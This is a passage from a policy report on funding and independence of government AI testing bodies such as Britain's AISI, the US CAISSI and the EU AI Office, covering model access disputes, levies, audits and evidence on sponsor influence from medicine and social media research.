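These figures leave out secure buildings, outside contractors and studies with human volunteers. Even without them, the middle total is more than ten times CAISSI's appropriation and slightly above the $100 million that Obernolte proposed. AISI's planned budget of £60 million a year, about $80 million, falls between the low and middle cases, and the government has promised it more. Britain could therefore adopt a strict rule fairly soon. If CAISSI adopted one before its budget grew, it would run fewer tests.

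Most of the difference between the cases comes from the cost of using developers' models, and the developers set that price. In the middle case, $48 million of public money would go each year to the companies whose products the center was testing. The center could ask for a discount, but a discount is also company help. A strict rule would have to distinguish a discount available to any large customer from a special favor, which would be difficult for an unreleased model because it has no other customers.

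### Public computers and private models

Governments can also own computers instead of renting them. Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has more than 5,000 Nvidia processors, about ten times as many as the largest testing cluster in the estimate above. AISI could use a share of a machine like this to run open-weight models and build its own tools without a cloud company metering the work.

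It couldn't run GPT-6 Astra there unless OpenAI supplied the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a computer needs to run the model. OpenAI would have good reason to hesitate, since anyone who stole the weights could use the model without OpenAI's safeguards. A shared university machine would probably not be secure enough to reassure OpenAI.

The Federation of American Scientists cites researchers who think neither today's data centers nor developers' laboratories could keep out the most capable foreign governments. It therefore proposes a facility with no connection to outside networks, protected to the level that the research organization RAND calls Security Level 5. Less sensitive tests could run on the Energy Department's computers. The secure facility would take a long time to build. Without it, the center couldn't hold a developer's weights safely, which would severely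 limit its tests.

Until such a facility exists and developers agree to use it, most tests of closed models will have to run on the developers' computers. Even if a tester pays full price for every token, it still sends its questions to the company it is testing.

### AISI's lost access in September 2026

Public money can make a tester independent of donors, but not of the companies that control access to models or the politicians who can influence those companies. AISI ran into both forms of dependence in September 2026, although Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes it as the best-funded government AI body in the world.

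AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to some American organizations. De Zoete added that AISI still had early access to other leading models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

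On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) quoted an American official who explained that "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried.

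The reports don't establish how many models AISI lost access to. Mint says Anthropic appears to have followed the request with Mythos 5.1, but Bloomberg had found that the company gave no reason for withholding it. OpenAI declined to comment. British officials played down the effect, and ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

The White House reversed its position within three weeks. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that American developers could again give AISI early access. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the change followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini is Google's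 model, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so this example doesn't show that AISI had received the models it was missing.

Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan's answer is for Britain to develop more of its own technology. That might eventually give ministers more bargaining power, but it wouldn't give AISI access to the next American model.

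More money would not have helped AISI in September, because nobody was selling what it needed. Company gifts didn't protect it either, since the White House made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic even though both back AISI's Alignment Project. A diplomatic agreement with Washington might have helped more than money or company gifts.

The American government also helps decide which companies can use advanced models early. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need official approval for their early-access partners. The White House calls the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources dispute that. If they are right, a tester outside the United States has to keep the goodwill of both the developer and the White House.

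### How CAISSI went quiet

CAISSI's problem was the reverse of AISI's. It kept its access to models but lost control over what it could tell the public.

In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down its week-old web announcement of CAISI's latest testing agreements, Reuters found (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, ARY News, 2026). White House officials had told the center to remove it while they finished the president's executive order on AI, according to the Wall Street Journal (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, Hindustan Times).

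In June, after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. The Journal's sources said the center kept testing models internally. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over model testing. They resented it because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISSI was already doing. These accounts come from unnamed people, some of whom may have been on the losing side of the dispute.

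The companies CAISI tests do not seem to have asked it to stay silent. OpenAI spoke to officials about preserving the center's power, according to the Hindustan Times version of the story. It had an interest in doing so, because national security officials might slow companies' launches, as analysts told the Journal. But in this dispute, the pressure on the center came from the government that funds it.

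By November, officials had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The center had no permanent director, and Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. Defenders of the arrangement say that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. If that happened, companies could influence a tester through politicians without giving the tester anything.

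Politicians can shape the testing agenda too. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a matter of national security and secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. A White House focused on security might therefore steer testing toward hacking, just as a donor could by giving credits.

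Outsiders have also struggled to learn how the government's wider testing scheme works. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about it and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the cyber director's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

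### Protecting a public tester from its government

A strict public-money rule would make CAISSI more dependent on politicians, because Congress and the White House would control all of its income. Supporters of mixed funding could argue that a foundation with company money would keep some work going if Congress cut the budget. But private money would not have let CAISSI publish in June, because the center had enough money to write its reports and lacked only permission to release them.

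Changes in the law could help more. Transformer argues that writing the center into law would help insulate it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The House Science Committee's bill would write the center into law and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and could decide whether to publish, so the White House could probably still stop the reports.

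The bill would also preserve some of the developers' control, because the center would need a developer's consent to publish information that developer had supplied. The section creating the center would expire five years after becoming law. If the bill became law this December, the center would lose its legal basis in December 2031, about nine months before the end of the last fiscal year for which the bill authorizes money.

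The Federation of American Scientists proposes a multiyear appropriation with its own budget line, and a review by Congress's audit office after three years. This would make it harder to punish the center through its yearly funding. To prevent another halt like the one in June, Congress would also have to require the center to publish its findings, except for details that would help an attacker.

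## The case for compulsory company contributions

Supporters of compulsory contributions share the worry about company gifts, but they don't think taxpayers should pay for the tests either. They argue that developers should bear the cost of checking their models because they create the risks and earn the revenue. Developers should not choose whether to contribute, when, or for what. A tax would keep a company that dislikes a report from quietly withdrawing its support, as it can when it gives credits voluntarily.

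A government could charge developers a levy or fee and give the money to its tester. It could legally require them to supply access and technical help, as the European Union has partly done. Or it could make them hire private auditors.

### Drug companies' fees to the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, has charged drug companies for its reviews since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Congress writes a base sum into the law. Each year the FDA adjusts the sum for inflation and workload, then divides it among the companies. A fifth comes from fees on new applications and the rest from annual fees on approved products. In fiscal 2026 the fee was about $4.7 million for a full application with clinical data and about $442,000 for each approved product. A company owes the application fee when it applies, and the amount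 is the same whether the FDA approves or rejects the drug.

In recent years, industry fees, including separate ones for generic drugs, have covered roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. The FDA can collect the main drug fees only if Congress keeps public funding above a set floor. This rule makes it harder for Congress to use the fees as a reason to cut that funding, a risk that also exists with voluntary gifts.

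Companies help write the terms of the fee program, though they cannot choose their reviewer or earmark their fees. The law expires every five years. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate with the industry's trade associations over how the agency will spend the money and how quickly it will work. The FDA also consults patient and consumer groups and publishes minutes of the industry meetings. It then sends Congress a package that includes a letter listing its performance goals. For most new kinds of drug, the goal is to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months of accepting them for review. Congress has renewed the law six times, and the current version runs until the end of September 2027. If it lapsed, the FDA would lose the money that pays many of its reviewers, so legislators have a strong reason to accept the package largely unchanged.

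Jonathan Darrow, Jerry Avorn and Aaron Kesselheim found in 2020 that FDA review times fell from more than three years in 1983 to less than one year in 2017. Some of that drop came before companies began paying fees or had other causes, but the fees paid for many more reviewers.

The evidence on safety is mixed. Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons rose slightly, from 3.10% in the eight years before the law to 3.47% in the eight years after it. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. Also in 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approval had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn had caused the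 loss of at most about 56,000.

None of this shows that reviewers went easy on companies because companies paid them. The deadlines came with the money, and the Carpenter result suggests that they were more dangerous than the money itself. AI developers would probably ask for deadlines too. OpenAI has already proposed that a developer could release its model if CAISSI ran out of time. If a levy came with a promise to finish every test in two weeks, the tester might drop the slow studies with human volunteers, and companies would have influenced the testing agenda even though their contributions were compulsory.

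### What a levy on AI developers might look like

Suppose a government wants to raise $106 million a year, the middle estimate given earlier for a fully independent center, from three developers that sell advanced models. The largest has $60 billion in revenue and releases six models a year, the second has $38 billion and releases four, and the smallest has $2 billion and releases two. The government could charge a flat fee for each model, take the same percentage of each developer's revenue, or copy the FDA's proportions by raising a fifth from model fees and the rest from revenue.

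| Developer | Flat fee per model | Share of revenue | One-fifth models, four-fifths revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ($60 billion, 6 models) | $53.0 million | $63.6 million | $61.5 million |
| Second ($38 billion, 4 models) | $35.3 million | $40.3 million | $39.3 million |
| Smallest ($2 billion, 2 models) | $17.7 million | $2.1 million | $5.2 million |

The flat fee costs the smallest developer nearly 0.9% of its revenue and the largest less than 0.1%. It also gives every developer a reason to call a new model a minor update. The revenue charge avoids both problems, but 60% of the tester's income then comes from one company.

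A company required by law to contribute can't threaten to stop paying. But if the law fixed the rate instead of the total, the tester's budget would fall whenever the company's revenue did, and the tester might hesitate to publish something that would hurt sales. Fixing the total, as Congress more or less does for the FDA, removes most of this problem. If the largest developer's revenue halved, the other two developers would pay more and the tester would still receive $106 million.

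Even the largest bill in the table is about 0.1% of the payer's revenue. The cost to developers is therefore a weak objection to a levy of this size, except for small companies under a flat fee. A better objection is that a levy does not guarantee access to models, so the largest developer could pay its $63.6 million and still refuse to hand over its next model.

### The EU's power to inspect models

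Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose AI model, including its source code, and can fine a developer that fails to provide it. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their products. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. *Article 92* of the Act allows the office to evaluate a model to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, if the developer's documents are not enough. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm, especially after a warning from the EU's panel of independent scientists.

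The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has been in force since August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the regulation, the Commission sets the form of access and the time limit in its decision. It can ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the system while using it. It can have as much access as the developer's own employees.

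The Commission may also set a minimum speed and volume at which the model must respond. This is much like a compulsory contribution of compute, because the developer must set aside enough machines to meet the standard. The access rules mention neither payment for this use nor help from engineers, but developers must ensure that no technical obstacle seriously hinders the evaluation, which would presumably take some staff time.

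The Commission can order a developer to switch off logging so that the developer can't see the test, but AISI can only request this.

The Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any developer, and what contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. An expert who relied on donated credits could have trouble passing this check, since credits are a shared resource, though the regulation doesn't mention them. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission makes the choice.

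### What the EU code promises evaluators

The more generous promises of compute and engineering help are in a separate document, the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice. Developers of the most advanced models can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer that signs must give its evaluation teams:

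- adequate access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards
- relevant information, such as training data and earlier test results
- enough time, with 20 business days given as suitable for most tests
- a compute budget that allows for long runs, parallel runs and repeats
- adequate staff, plus engineering support, for example to find software bugs that make a model look less capable than it is

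Independent outside evaluators must receive adequate access, information, time and other resources on the same terms. Twenty business days is four weeks, whereas AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developer must not store or analyze the evaluators' test runs without their permission.

After release, the developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. For an outside team running tests as large as those described earlier, free access could be worth millions of dollars. But the code doesn't define "adequate", so a developer could offer much less and argue that it had complied.

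The developer also picks the evaluators. They must have relevant expertise and good security, and the developer must explain its choice and describe the resources they received in a report to the AI Office. The code gives AISI and CAISSI no separate right to compute or engineers, so either would presumably benefit only if a developer chose it. So the AI Office has the strongest right to access, while the clearest promise of compute and engineering support goes to evaluators the developer appoints.

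A developer can release a model without outside testing in two cases. The first is when the model is about as safe as an earlier one and scores no higher on relevant tests, apart from trivial differences. The second is when the developer searched early for outside evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The second exemption is reasonable while good evaluators are scarce, but the developer decides how attractive to make the job.

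Industry critics of an earlier draft objected that promising evaluators compute budgets and engineering support went far beyond normal practice. They were probably right about normal practice, but the main argument for putting the promise in writing is that government testers often get much less.

### What the EU can enforce now

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, 3% would be €600 million. In an emergency, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market if it finds initial evidence that the developer has broken the law.

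The code remains voluntary. Developers can show compliance in other ways, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Developers that don't sign must still evaluate their most advanced models and deal with the systemic risks. The Commission's examples of these risks include biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

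The AI Office first used its new powers on August 29, when it sent developers formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of questions covered safety, security and independent outside evaluations. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received the requests. Inadequate answers can lead to an evaluation, but there seems to be no public record of one under Article 92 yet.

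The AI Office may also struggle to carry out many evaluations. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff, about as many as CAISSI seems to have. A legal right to a model's weights is of little use without staff who know how to work with them, and a duty of access doesn't settle who pays those staff.

Compulsion may also make companies' conversations with testers less helpful. OpenAI's weekly meetings with AISI about ChatGPT Agent were voluntary. A regulator can compel a company to hand over source code, but it can't easily compel an engineer to point out that testers are looking for weaknesses in the wrong place. Once fines are possible, the company's lawyers will probably want to attend the meetings. Still, AISI did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 through voluntary cooperation.

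The EU's power is also limited to developers that put models on the European market, so the EU probably could not inspect a model offered only to American organizations, such as Mythos 5.1.

### The White House accord

The United States has taken a much lighter approach. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

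The accord isn't law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The text leaves open turning the commitments into law later. For now, a company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no penalty under the accord.

It's also unclear how independent the auditors will be. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards themselves.

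On December 3, the companies agreed to each hire an outside auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

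Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that leaving independence undefined creates a loophole. Her example is a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls and then audits them. An auditor could also agree to look at only a few controls and issue a favorable report that customers take as a judgment on the whole system. The problem is real, although Schellman sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favored accredited firms.

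These audits would also check different things from CAISSI's tests. An auditor might confirm that a company's alarm goes off when a model tries to break into another computer, without measuring how good the model is at breaking in. The accord doesn't give CAISSI any access, compute or money.

### Auditors who need to keep their clients

An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has a reason to please that company. Suppose an audit firm earns $3 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years. A harsh report might cost the firm $15 million in future fees, plus business from other developers who hear about it. Missing a disaster could also hurt the firm's reputation, but disasters are rare and the contract comes up for renewal every year.

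The risk of capture depends more on who controls the money than on who provides it. In an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, reports became more accurate when auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central pool and had their work checked. A government could do something similar for AI by collecting a levy from companies and assigning the auditors itself.

### Licensed private regulators

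Another proposal, regulatory markets, is meant to make competition between auditors benefit the public. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield put it forward in 2019. The government would set safety targets and license private regulators, and each developer would have to hire one of its choice. Private regulators could pay higher salaries than a public body and compete to find better ways of detecting unsafe models.

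Private regulators might also compete to be lenient. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this risk with 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies, which tend to copy whatever strategies pay best. A regulator can invest in good testing or save the money and catch nothing. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before deciding how careful to be. Good testing costs more than regulators can recover from their clients, so without government help they choose the cheap option. A flat subsidy for every regulator doesn't change that choice, because careless regulators receive it too.

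Paying a regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches would not reward testing that deters every company from being unsafe, because there would be nobody left to catch. Suppose good testing leaves the regulator $1 million out of pocket and the bounty is $2 million. If good testing makes every company behave safely, the regulator collects no bounties and loses $1 million, whereas it would break even by testing badly.

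Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives," in which the government pays the regulator unless it missed unsafe behavior it should have found. In the same example, a careful regulator would receive $2 million and keep $1 million after costs, while a careless one would keep the full $2 million whenever the government failed to notice its mistakes. If the government noticed half of them, the careless regulator would also average $1 million, so the government would have to notice more than half to make careful testing more profitable.

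A market of private regulators would still need a strong government tester to check their work. It would also need public money or a levy, because client fees alone don't pay for good testing in Bova and colleagues' model. They find that when the risks are uncertain, such a market can balance safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation can. But their result comes from simulated companies, and nobody has tried such a market for advanced AI. American proposals to have CAISI certify private auditors are a step toward one.

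### How much choice companies would keep

| Design | Can a developer refuse? | Who picks the tester? | Who decides what to test, and when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy for a government tester | It must pay, but could withhold its model | Government | Government, unless companies negotiate deadlines |
| EU evaluation under Article 92 | Only by risking a fine | AI Office | AI Office |
| Outside evaluation under the EU code | Yes, if it shows compliance another way | Developer, from qualified evaluators | Developer and evaluator, within the code's minimum terms |
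| Audit under the White House accord | Yes, without a legal penalty | Probably the developer | Probably the developer and auditor |
| Licensed private regulator | No | Developer, from a government list | Government sets targets and the regulator chooses methods |

A levy and a duty of access would work better together than separately. The $106 million budget in the earlier example includes $48 million for using developers' models. If the law required developers to provide that access free, the levy would need to raise only $58 million, and the largest developer's share would fall from $63.6 million to $34.8 million under the revenue formula. The tester would also no longer have to pay the companies it tests or ask them for a discount.

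This combination would need new legislation in both countries, and the current American administration prefers to let companies police themselves. A levy also wouldn't protect the tester from its own government, since the White House could still block CAISI's reports.

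## Do sponsors and loaned staff change results? Evidence from other fields

The disagreement over whether public bodies should accept company help is mostly about a factual question, whether the help changes what they study or what they find. Nobody has answered this for AISI or CAISI, because the public record contains too few gifts and loans to compare. Researchers know much more about medicine, where companies have paid for studies of their own products for decades. Some evidence also comes from social media research, aviation, patents and securities law.

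### Company money and drug trials

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, has pooled the most results. Its 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh and colleagues, includes 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funders. Together, the papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

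The review reports each difference as a risk ratio, where 1 means that the outcome was equally common in company-funded studies and in the others.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favor the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favor the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harm favor the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
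| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

If half of the independently funded studies of a drug found that it worked, then at a ratio of 1.27, about 64% of the company-funded studies would too. The figure for harm comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to show anything. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

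On the usual checklist for study methods, company-funded studies did better than others at blinding, which means hiding who is getting which treatment, and about as well at assigning patients to groups and keeping track of them. Any bias must therefore come from something the checklist misses. A company might compare its drug with a weak rival, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Lisa Bero, a University of Colorado professor who worked on the review, gave an example at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Of 19 company-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain, seven were never published.

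Company-sponsored trials could also produce more favorable results without any bias, because companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work, while a public funder may test drugs that are less likely to succeed. Nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random, so these comparisons can't establish Cochrane's conclusion that company sponsorship "leads to" more favorable results.

Other studies have mixed results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) covers 409 trials with company funding. The results favored the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by companies and in 80% of those with mixed funding. However, these were the most-cited trials, and successful drugs attract more citations than failed ones. In surgery, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*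 counts 11 earlier studies of the question. Five found a link between sponsorship and positive results, and six did not.

The ratio of 1.27 is a poor guide to how cloud credits would affect AISI, because drug companies do much more than pay. In 200 company-funded drug trials that Bero described, the sponsor helped design 92%, analyse the data in 73% and report the results of 87%. AISI writes its own tasks and scoring rules before a model arrives, and a company that donates computing time has no part in the analysis. The drug trials are more like a developer's test of its own model, or an audit that the developer commissions.

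But the usual checks on method didn't explain the gap between sponsors. Outsiders could therefore find nothing wrong with one of CAISSI's tests and still not know whether a gift had made a difference. The weaker agreement between results and conclusions is also a reason to be careful about how testers write their summaries. Suppose AISI correctly measures that an attack on a chatbot works one time in five. It must then judge whether to call the safeguards "strong" or "unreliable", and goodwill toward a donor could affect that wording more easily than the measurement.

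### Which questions sponsors pay for

Bero and colleagues also searched for every study, in any field, of how company sponsors affect the choice of research questions, and found 36 published up to September 2017.

Nineteen studies compared the topics of company-funded research with those of other research and found that companies tended to favor products, processes and activities they could sell. Seven studies drew on internal company documents and described how industries had steered whole fields toward topics that supported their legal and political positions. The other ten asked researchers about their experiences, and most of the researchers knew that a sponsor could affect their choice of topic.

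The National Academies record includes three examples from Bero. Coca-Cola was much more likely to fund research on exercise than on sugar. Food companies preferred to fund studies of single nutrients, which they can add to a product, over studies of whole diets. Five tobacco companies funded a Center for Indoor Air Research. Its peer-reviewed projects examined whether carpets gave off harmful fumes and whether office plants cleaned the air, but none focused on secondhand smoke.

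Most of this evidence can't show that money changed anyone's mind. A comparison of research topics looks the same whether Coca-Cola persuaded scientists to study exercise or found scientists who already did. Internal documents are better evidence of intent, but they usually become public through lawsuits, so they overrepresent industries that ended up in court. Researchers also disagree about how much companies have skewed universities' work. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* cites studies on both sides and points out that surveys and interviews may miss influences that researchers don't notice.

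Evidence that sponsors influence the choice of research topic is more relevant to a government tester than the evidence on drug trial results, because a donor can influence that choice without any access to the tests. It applies best to earmarked help. When Amazon promised credits to the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2024, it named the kinds of testing methods it was interested in, much as Coca-Cola might name exercise as a research topic. Unrestricted credits would leave more of that choice to AISI.

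### The alcohol trial that NIH cancelled

In February 2018, researchers backed by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, began enrolling volunteers in a trial of moderate drinking. They planned to assign 7,800 people to have either about one drink a day or none, and to compare how many in each group developed heart disease or diabetes. NIH cancelled the trial four months later, with 105 people enrolled.

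The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, part of NIH, expected to spend $20 million over ten years on a study of moderate drinking and cardiovascular health. Private donors were to provide $67.7 million, according to Healio's *NIH ends funding for study of moderate alcohol consumption, CV health* (2018). The corporate funders were Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard. Their money went through the Foundation for the NIH, a nonprofit that collects and distributes company donations so that donors can't influence a study, as Scientific American's *Controversial Alcohol Study Cancelled by U.S. Health Agency* explains.

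The companies had been discussing the trial for about two years before the foundation became involved. Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge (2020), in *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial*, analyzed emails that NIH had published after its investigation. The first contact came in 2013, when two academic researchers approached Diageo. Diageo brought in trade associations, and the International Center for Alcohol Policies gathered scientific comments from other producers. Companies discussed the plans with researchers and officials on conference calls and over meals. They wanted the government institute to have a central role so that other scientists would be more likely to accept the findings.

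The officials knew that the trial was very unlikely to happen without the companies' money, so they tried to persuade the companies to fund it. Lorraine Gunzerath, a former official at the institute, told The New York Times that NIH only had to "make a business case to the industry" (quoted in Borkowski, 2018). She added that the companies would have declined to pay if they hadn't liked the proposed research team. In a 2015 email, before anyone had enrolled in the trial, officials and researchers discussed telling the companies that "one of the important findings will be showing that moderate drinking is safe".

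NIH (2018) also found that institute staff's long contact with Kenneth Mukamal, who became the lead investigator, had effectively steered the grant to a scientist they had already chosen. According to Scientific American, the proposal sent to the foundation in 2015 left out the earlier meetings with the companies. When peer reviewers warned that industry input could bias the findings, a senior official advised Mukamal's team to ignore them.

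Mitchell and colleagues list 14 aspects of the study that the companies raised, including the number of participants, whether breast cancer would count as an outcome, whether to exclude women with a family history of it, and how the researchers would announce bad results. One executive suggested narrowing the age range. Independent experts later told NIH that the trial was too small and too short to assess cancer properly, and that its main measure of heart disease didn't include heart failure. NIH's working group concluded that the trial "could show benefits while missing harms".

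It is harder to tell how far the companies caused those flaws. Mukamal replied that private sponsors had given "no input or direction whatsoever" on the design and had not contacted the study's staff since it began. Three outside scientific panels and ten ethics boards had approved the plan, according to the statement in Healio. The denial of any input is hard to reconcile with the emails. But Mitchell and colleagues don't report that any company demanded a shorter trial or the omission of heart failure. They conclude that officials, researchers and executives produced the bias together, because a study that had to appeal to alcohol companies was unlikely to test thoroughly for harm.

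The companies also used the conversations to ask about other work. An executive from a spirits trade association repeatedly questioned an official about an unrelated grant for research on how privatizing alcohol sales affects drinking. NIH's reviewers noticed that the institute had cut funding for some kinds of policy research, but they said that such priorities often change. Nobody has shown that the companies caused the cut, and Mitchell and colleagues want a closer investigation. If the companies did cause it, it would be a rare documented case of donors shifting a public body's wider agenda.

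Industry funding doesn't seem to have biased all research on alcohol and the heart. *Has industry funding biased studies of the protective effects of alcohol* (McCambridge and Hartwell, 2014) compared long-term studies with and without possible industry funding, and found signs of a funding effect for stroke but not for heart disease or deaths from all causes. In studies with possible industry funding, drinkers' risk of stroke was 12% lower than non-drinkers', while in the other studies it was 7% higher, an increase small enough to be chance. The evidence on review articles is less reassuring. *The emperor has no clothes* found that all reviews with industry funding connections reported benefits from light drinking, while the wider literature was mixed.

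The trial resembles a company gift to a government tester more closely than anything in the Cochrane review, because a public agency was in charge and needed the money. The officials worked out what the companies would pay for and offered it without being threatened. CAISI's staff could do the same if they had an expensive project in mind and only Nvidia or Google could provide the processors. A nonprofit foundation like the one the Institute for Progress proposes for NIST would not prevent this by itself, since NIH already had one.

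AI safety testing also differs greatly from the alcohol trial. Alcohol companies were to provide about two-thirds of the trial's $100 million, whereas AISI can pay for most of its tests itself. A skewed result is easier to catch in AI testing because another team can repeat many of the tests within weeks once a model is on sale, while a ten-year trial is almost impossible to repeat. And although a brewer can't take the risks out of alcohol, a developer can often fix a flaw that a tester finds.

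The example therefore applies more to a long study of emotional dependence on chatbots than to a week of hacking tests. The long study would be expensive and hard to repeat, and a bad result could threaten the product.

### Social media companies and the academics who study them

Academics who study social media depend on companies for data, much as AISI depends on developers for models. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) took 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and searched public records for links between the papers' 1,210 authors and Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. They counted a link if an author had worked for one of these companies, received money from it, or written a paper with its staff in the previous three to five years, depending on the journal's rules.

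In 49% of the papers, at least one author had such a link, but readers could see it in only 20%. Even among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had at least one author with a link. Of the 1,210 authors, only 21% had any link, and the 10% with the most support accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration.

Company links also varied by topic. They were unusually common in research on users who share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This is consistent with companies preferring research on users' faults to research on the product's faults. But research on mental health and political behavior, which could also embarrass the companies, had about the expected share of links.

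The measure is broad. A paper counts as having industry ties if one co-author once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee, even if the new paper is about the platform X. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also can't tell whether the ties changed what people studied or whether companies chose people who already studied those topics. They estimate that only one paper in five had no industry ties among its authors, editors and reviewers, but this figure is even less reliable because it extrapolates from 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named.

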